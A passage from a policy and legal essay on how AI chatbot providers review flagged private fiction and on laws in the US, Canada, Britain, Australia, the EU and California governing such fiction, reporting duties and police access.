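A provider could have its reviewers read in stages. The reviewer would first see the flagged passage and a few lines around it, without the account holder's name. That would be enough to dismiss many false flags. If the passage still looked forbidden, the reviewer could open more of the same story, since the rest might clear the writer. Opening the writer's other stories should require a second person's approval and new grounds, such as a real person's address or signs of a plan outside the fiction.

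OpenAI would reply that some dangers become clear only over a long conversation or across several. That objection is serious when the reviewer is looking for a planned attack, but much weaker for forbidden fiction, because the violation is in the text itself and a writer's other stories cannot make a permitted scene forbidden.

Removing names is harder in fiction than in a customer-service chat. Software may be unable to distinguish a character named Emma from the writer's sister, and deleting every name would make the story hard to follow. Replacing each name consistently, such as changing every "Emma" to "Person 1", would work better but would not guarantee anonymity. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, told Smalley that detailed chats over several months can identify people even without their names. If a reviewer suspects a real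 threat, someone must be able to restore the names, because the possible victim's identity may be the most important fact in the session.

Using employees instead of subcontractors keeps the text within fewer companies. The Taskup contractor who leaked AI Dungeon stories in 2021 was at least two companies removed from OpenAI, which makes supervision difficult. But direct employment does not limit what reviewers read, and the people at xAI who felt they were eavesdropping were employees. Logging who opened each story, when and why would do more to discourage snooping, especially if someone outside the review team checked the log.

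Deletion is the only safeguard here that still works after a thief gets into the provider's systems. If a reviewer dismisses a flag, the provider can delete the review copy and remove the flag from the user's record. If the reviewer upholds it, the provider needs to keep the relevant text until the appeal period ends, or a wrongly banned writer would have no way to prove the mistake. However, deleting the review copy achieves little if the full session remains on the provider's server, and a court can order the provider to preserve text it meant to delete.

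When a moderator dismisses a flag, the provider could tell the user that a moderator read part of their story and found nothing wrong. The message would upset some people, and a provider should be able to delay it during an investigation of a credible threat. But without such notices, users can't learn how often the monitor wrongly flags their work. Latitude now takes prompt notice more seriously than it did in 2021. It says it told players immediately when someone accessed its storage servers in August 2022.

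An outside auditor could check the access logs, the deletion dates and the share of flags that reviewers dismissed without opening a story. To test whether the decisions were right, the auditor would have to read some of the text. Writers who had appealed could be asked for permission, although they would not be representative of everyone flagged.

### What providers promise now

OpenAI's April 2026 account of how it handles violence and other harm is fairly detailed, but it includes few of these safeguards.

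| Safeguard | What OpenAI promises for flagged chats |
|---|---|
| Removing names | Limited access to user information, without details |
| Showing only the flagged passage | No, reviewers also consider the surrounding conversation |
| Fresh grounds for opening other chats | None required, and reviewers may consider behaviour over time |
| Employees only | "Trained personnel", who could be employees or contractors |
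| Access logs | Secure systems, with no mention of logs |
| Short retention | No period given |
| Notice afterwards | For users it penalises, but no promise for those it clears |
| Outside audit | No mention |

OpenAI may have safeguards it has not described. For example, it may well log access, since large companies often do. But users cannot rely on safeguards it has not promised.

Anthropic allows only a small number of authorised staff to read flagged conversations found through Clio. Meta relies partly on rules against misuse, and told Fortune that any unauthorised sharing of personal information breaks its policies. Such a rule lets Meta punish a contractor who leaks a chat, but hiding the user's name would protect the user before a leak happens. Latitude needs fewer safeguards than the others because its staff see a blocked scene only if a player sends it in.

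Privacy promises also need to hold when a platform changes owners. Character.AI updated its privacy policy on 1 July 2026, while it was trying to sell its assets, and the policy allows it to transfer personal information if the company is sold. The Justice Department wants Character.AI to show what earlier versions allowed and whether it gave users enough notice of the changes. Saubestre expects a buyer to be bound by the old policy, but notes that the buyer could change its practices with users' consent, perhaps by offering incentives. She thinks users should have to opt in before their data goes to the buyer. Bradbury (2026) reports in *Private chats could be part of this AI company's bankruptcy sale* that adults who do not want their role-play to move with the platform can still delete their accounts. Character.AI expects to complete the sale around 31 December if the court approves it.

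## What the law allows and requires

A sexual story about an invented 15-year-old, written with a chatbot and shown to nobody, can be a crime in Canada and Australia. Merely keeping such a story at home usually isn't a crime in the United States or Britain. Other laws govern what the company running the chatbot must report, when it may call the police and how it may use records of someone's fantasies.

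### Invented text in American law

US federal law defines child pornography as a "visual depiction" of a minor in sexually explicit conduct, according to the appeals court ruling in LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). A written story doesn't meet that definition, however explicit it is. It also falls outside 18 U.S.C. § 1466A, a 2003 law that bans obscene drawings and computer images of minors even if the minor doesn't exist.

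Text can still be obscene, and the First Amendment does not protect obscenity. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene if it meets three conditions: the average person, applying community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a "prurient" (roughly, unhealthy) interest in sex; it shows or describes sexual conduct in a patently offensive way; and, taken as a whole, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. In 2008 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld Dwight Whorley's convictions, including obscenity convictions for emails that described the sexual abuse of children only in text.

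The *Miller* test is easier to apply to a finished book than to a private session. A novelist may have used the model for one difficult scene and written the rest elsewhere, so a jury that saw only the session could not judge the work as a whole.

### What a person may keep at home

In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned a man's conviction for possessing obscene films, holding that the government may not dictate what people read or watch in their own homes. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) made an exception for sexual images of real children, because they record a crime against the child and buying them encourages more abuse. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court struck down a ban that covered virtual images even if they were not obscene and no child was harmed in making them.

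Steven Anderegg's case fell between these rulings. He allegedly ran Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on his own laptop and made hundreds of realistic sexual images of young children who did not exist. Prosecutors charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images and with sending some to a minor. On 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of the possession charge.

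The government had argued that offenders could use such images to groom children, that the images might normalise abuse, that a ban would shrink the market for real abuse images, and that convincing fakes make real abuse harder to prosecute. The judges replied that the Supreme Court had rejected all four arguments in 2002. They had misgivings about applying that ruling to today's technology, but as a lower court they had to follow it. They also looked at some of the research on whether such material leads to offending and found it inconclusive.

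The ruling binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, and the other charges against Anderegg remain. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, the Eighth Circuit upheld a conviction for *receiving* obscene anime images, reasoning that the First Amendment does not protect obscenity whether the children are real or fictional. In March 2026, Seaton's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to take the case (Hall and Carpenter (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*). Two of the three Anderegg judges said that lower courts would benefit from the Supreme Court's guidance.

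Anderegg's case was about images, but its reasoning covers a written story at least as well, because *Stanley* depended on where the material was, not what it showed. The ruling mostly helps a writer who runs an open model at home, as Anderegg did. A ChatGPT user sends prompts and receives the story over the internet, and leaves a copy on OpenAI's servers. The Supreme Court has held that *Stanley* gives nobody a right to transport obscene material across state lines, even for private use. A prosecutor could therefore try to charge the transmission instead of the possession. Such a charge seems unlikely for text nobody else has seen, but the writer would be relying on the prosecutor not to bring it.

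### Canada's exception for private work

Canada's Criminal Code covers written material whose dominant characteristic is the description, for a sexual purpose, of illegal sexual activity with someone under 18, even if the child is imaginary. The Code allows a defence for work that has a legitimate purpose, such as art, and poses no undue risk of harm to children.

John Robin Sharpe challenged the possession law after police and customs officers seized material that included his own stories. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the law in *R. v. Sharpe* (2001) but read two exceptions into it. The relevant one protects written or visual material "created by the accused alone, and held by the accused alone", for personal use only, according to York University's *The Sharpe decision on possession and distribution of child pornography*. At a second trial in 2002, the judge convicted Sharpe over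 photographs but acquitted him over the stories, partly because they had some artistic merit.

A story written with a hosted model may fail both halves of the exception. The writer could argue that they created it alone, since no other person took part and a model is a tool, like a spelling checker. That argument is reasonable when the model tidies the writer's own sentences. It is much weaker when the writer types "continue" and the model generates the explicit scene, because the Court was protecting self-expression and most of that text is not the writer's own expression.

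The requirement to hold the work alone is harder to meet, because the provider keeps a copy that its staff may be able to open. The Criminal Law Notebook says that only the creator and the people depicted may possess material under the private-use exception, and the provider is neither. A court might treat the server like a rented locker, especially if only the user held the key, as with NovelAI's stored stories. But a careful Canadian lawyer would have to warn a client that a story on an ordinary chatbot may be illegal, even if the same story in a notebook would be protected. Running the model on a home computer meets this requirement but doesn't settle who created the work.

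This result is odd because the Court made the exception to protect private imagination, and many people now write private stories on computers they don't own. Parliament or the courts could extend the exception to stories that a provider stores but doesn't read. Until they do, a story may be criminal partly because a provider can read it.

### Britain and Australia

British law bans possession of indecent photographs of children, realistic composites and some drawings, but these bans do not cover text. The Obscene Publications Act 1959 makes it a crime to publish obscene writing, and in 2012 the Court of Appeal held that an explicit online chat with one other person can count as publishing. It is doubtful whether typing the same words to a model would count. Since 2015 it has also been a crime to possess advice or guidance about sexually abusing children, so a story that worked as a manual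 could be illegal.

Australia's federal Criminal Code is stricter and has no exception like Sharpe's for private work. Its definition of "child abuse material" includes text that describes someone who is, or seems to be, under 18 in sexual activity, if reasonable people would find it offensive in all the circumstances. A court must consider any literary or artistic merit. The Code makes it a crime to use the internet to access, send or request such material, so prompting a hosted model for it could itself be an offence.

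The easiest policy for a provider with users in all four countries is to apply the strictest law to everyone. That explains some limits on output better than American law does, but it doesn't explain why the provider would need to read an American's story.

### What a provider must report

The main American reporting law, 18 U.S.C. § 2258A, requires a provider to report to NCMEC as soon as reasonably possible once it has actual knowledge of an apparent violation of certain federal laws on child exploitation. Those laws cover child pornography, sex trafficking of minors and attempts to entice a minor into sex. A large provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first offence.

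A story about an invented child involves none of these crimes, so the provider need not report it. OpenAI's practice of banning users who write such stories and reporting apparent CSAM therefore follows the law fairly closely. Reporting invented text as well would be voluntary. But a provider may have to report a supposed story in which a user describes what they are doing to a real child, because it could reveal a crime that the law requires providers to report.

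The statute also states that it does not require providers to monitor users or search for violations. A provider can therefore easily avoid the duty by not looking, since it will then rarely know of any violations. But leaving searches voluntary protects privacy and also helps prosecutions, because if the government required a search, a court might treat it as a government search and throw out the evidence for lack of a warrant.

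Canada also requires internet services to report child sexual abuse material, and its legal definition includes writing. A company may therefore have to notify Canadian police about a story that it would not have to report in the United States. Like the American law, the Canadian one does not require companies to search for this material.

### Why it matters whether an employee looked

The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the US government but not by private companies. If a company has examined something, police may generally repeat its search without a warrant but may not expand it. Two cases about email show why it can matter whether a person at the company looked.

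In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software identified one of four images attached to an email as a match for a known abuse image. AOL sent the email to NCMEC, where an analyst opened it and all four attachments. The Tenth Circuit held that NCMEC was a government body or acting as one, and that the analyst had gone further than AOL, which had not opened the email or its attachments.

In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched Wilson's four attachments with images that its staff had already classed as child abuse. A police officer opened the attachments without a warrant, although nobody at Google had looked at them. The Ninth Circuit held that this was an unlawful search because the officer learned what the images showed, while Google had learned only that they matched. Two other appeals courts have allowed police to open matched files because a match makes the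 content almost certain.

Their reasoning does not fit stories well. A hash match identifies a particular file, but a classifier's score is only a guess about what a text means, and most flags may be wrong when abuse is rare. If a provider sends police a flagged story that no employee has read, they have a strong reason to get a warrant before opening it. If a reviewer has read the flagged chapter, police can probably read that chapter without a warrant, but not the rest of the account.

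Human review can therefore weaken a writer's legal protection, which its defenders seldom mention. A reviewer may spare an innocent novelist a police visit, but if the reviewer gets it wrong, the police may be able to read the manuscript without a warrant. The doctrine also gives companies a reason to have staff open private material before reporting it, if they want their reports to be useful.

### Emergencies, warrants and lawsuits

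The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits when American communication and storage companies may disclose the contents of messages. One exception permits disclosure to the government if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires it without delay. The exception does not require providers to disclose anything, which is partly why the families of the Tumbler Ridge victims have to base their argument for a duty to warn on other sources.

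OpenAI does not limit referrals to cases of serious physical harm, but if the Act covers its chats, the company could use the emergency exception only in those cases. Whether the Act covers them is unsettled. Congress had in mind companies that carry messages between people. A chatbot company receives the message itself, and the Act lets the recipient of a message consent to its disclosure. Chats may therefore have less protection than emails.

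Canada's private-sector privacy law also allows disclosure in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security, but the company must promptly send written notice to the person whose information it disclosed. A writer wrongly reported under that rule should at least find out. American law does not require such a notice.

Outside emergencies, police normally need a warrant to make a provider hand over what a user wrote. They can get account details through a less demanding legal process. OpenAI received 620 government requests for information other than content in the first half of 2026, over four times as many as for content. Private litigants generally cannot use a subpoena to make an email company disclose its customers' messages, but a company that is a party to the suit may have to produce its records, as OpenAI did in its lawsuit with the New York Times.

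### Sexual fiction under European data protection law

The GDPR gives extra protection to "data concerning a natural person's sex life or sexual orientation". A company may use ordinary personal data if it has a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own interests. For data about someone's sex life, it must meet one of a short list of exceptions, chiefly explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Agreeing to general terms of service would probably not count as explicit consent.

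In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that the extra protection for sensitive data covers information that indirectly reveals a person's sexual orientation. A provider would therefore be unwise to assume that role-play is exempt because it is fiction. A companion app user who acts out fantasies as themselves reveals a good deal about their sex life, though a crime novelist's sex scene may reveal nothing about the novelist's. A label such as "sexual content, high risk" on an account could itself be protected data, even if the classifier was wrong.

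European law allows some monitoring. The GDPR requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and keep it no longer than necessary, so a filter that checks a reply and keeps nothing is much easier to justify than a reviewer who reads the session. People can also ask what data a company holds about them. The answer should normally include any flag, although the company can withhold some information, for example to protect other people. A European writer could therefore find out about a review that an American writer might never hear about.

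These rights are hard to use because a user has to suspect something before asking. Enforcement is also slow. For example, Italy fined Replika two years after issuing an order against it.

### California's law on companion chatbots

California's SB 243 has applied to companion chatbots since 1 January 2026. An operator must have and publish a procedure to keep its bot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer a user who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind them every three hours to take a break and that they are talking to a machine. It must also take steps to stop the bot from producing sexually explicit images for that user or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

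The law exempts a bot in a video game only if the bot sticks to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or explicit sex. AI Dungeon's narrator will write about almost anything, so it could hardly use that exemption, though Latitude might argue that the narrator is not a companion.

SB 243 leads companies to monitor chats in one sense, because software must recognise a suicidal message before the bot can respond to it. But operators can meet that requirement within the conversation, and the law does not require them to have staff read chats, to close accounts or to call the police. From July 2027, operators must report to the state each year how many crisis referrals they made, without including personal information about users.

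People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so a cautious company may show the hotline whenever a character in a tragedy despairs. That would annoy a playwright but do little harm, and it is worthwhile if the notice reaches some users who meant what they typed. It would be worse if the companion broke off the scene each time.

### Canada's Bill C-34

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the *Safe Social Media Act*, four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. As introduced, the bill would create a Digital Safety Commission and regulate large chatbots that can simulate a lasting human relationship (House of Commons of Canada, 2026). Four of its provisions matter most for private fiction.

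| Provision | What it would require | Likely effect on fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Section 49 | Measures to reduce the risk that a chatbot communicates harmful content | An output limit that covers written sexual content about minors |
| Section 51 | An immediate interruption, with a route to a human crisis service, if a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to harm themselves or kill or seriously injure someone | Dialogue could break off a story |
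| Section 17 | Guidelines from the Commission on when a company should notify the RCMP, Canada's national police | An official standard for referrals |
| Section 58 | A public safety plan that describes any criteria for notifying police | Writers could learn what might lead to a referral |

The bill gives written fiction less protection than pictures. It exempts some images that have a legitimate artistic purpose and pose no undue risk to children, but it has no such exemption for written descriptions of sexual activity with a child. The main category of banned text is limited to material that is predominantly sexual and seems to have a sexual purpose, so a serious novel about abuse should be safe. The bill also specifies that social media companies need not limit users' expression unreasonably, but its section on harmful chatbot replies has no such provision.

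An earlier bill, which died in 2025, excluded private messages and did not require companies to search for most harmful content. Before C-34, Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, argued in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* (2026) that a chatbot prompt deserves the same protection as an email or a search, because it is closer to those than to a public post. C-34 again states that companies need not search for harmful content, but its exemption for private messages applies to social media and other online services, not to chatbots.

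In the Epoch Times article *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a legal advocacy group, objects that companies would have to monitor every chat to know when to interrupt one. He expects them to report doubtful cases to the police to avoid penalties of up to 3% of global revenue. According to *Safe Social Media Act Tabled in the House of Commons*, by McNaughton, Kalinoski and colleagues, the maximum fine for defying a Commission order is 5% of global revenue or $20 million, whichever is greater.

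Neilson is right about the incentive but overstates what section 51 requires. The model already processes every message, so it could offer a crisis line without creating a flag or alerting anyone. Record-keeping is a greater threat to privacy. Section 25 requires companies to keep all the records needed to show whether they are complying, and a cautious company might therefore store every interrupted story.

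The guidelines on police referrals would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of someone killing or seriously injuring another person. That is a lower bar than OpenAI's standard of imminent and credible risk, although OpenAI's also covers lesser harms. A convincing fictional diary of a murderer might meet the guidelines' standard. The guidelines would not be binding, and the Commission must consider privacy and free expression when it writes them, so it could still advise companies to look for evidence outside the story.

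The disclosure rules are the best part of the bill. McCarthy Tétrault, a law firm, notes that operators would have to disclose how often they notify police. OpenAI has so far released a total for only one quarter. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, Owen and Hayes also favour disclosure of safety procedures. They warn that a law built mainly around reporting users would raise privacy concerns and neglect how companies design their chatbots.

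The bill is not yet law. The government's review, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), lists freedom of expression and protection from unreasonable search among the rights the bill may affect. British Columbia welcomed the bill but had wanted more, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). A House of Commons committee began hearings in November. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that on 5 December the committee had one day of testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year. Much of the debate has been about a ban on social media accounts for under-16s and the definition of hate speech. The government has a majority, so some version will probably pass, but the rules for chatbots could still change.

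### Where lawful monitoring is not legitimate

Latitude's searches of players' stories in 2021 failed most of the tests of legitimacy, but American law probably allowed them. The Constitution did not apply to Latitude, and the Stored Communications Act restricts what a provider discloses to others, not what it reads on its own servers. In the United States, therefore, the fact that a provider's monitoring is legal is little evidence that it is legitimate.

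An American provider that has staff read private stories about invented characters has chosen to do so, and cannot defend the practice as a legal requirement. The reporting statute requires no search and does not cover invented text, and SB 243 requires only an automated response.

A story can also be illegal without giving a provider a good reason to read it. A Canadian survivor who uses a chatbot to write about their own childhood abuse might fall outside the Sharpe exception merely because the provider has a copy. The provider has good legal reasons to keep its model from writing an illegal scene, but the possible offence does not make it less intrusive for a stranger to read the survivor's draft, or more useful to a child.

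European law comes closest to meeting the tests of legitimacy because it requires companies to justify their use of intimate data, limit it and disclose it on request. Bill C-34 would go further for some social media users. If a company removed a post as sexual content about a child, the person who posted it would get notice, a chance to respond and a right to have the decision reconsidered. The bill gives no similar rights to a chatbot user who loses an account over an unpublished story, even though that user has no audience who might notice if the company made a mistake. The committee could give chatbot users the same rights when it considers amendments in the new year.
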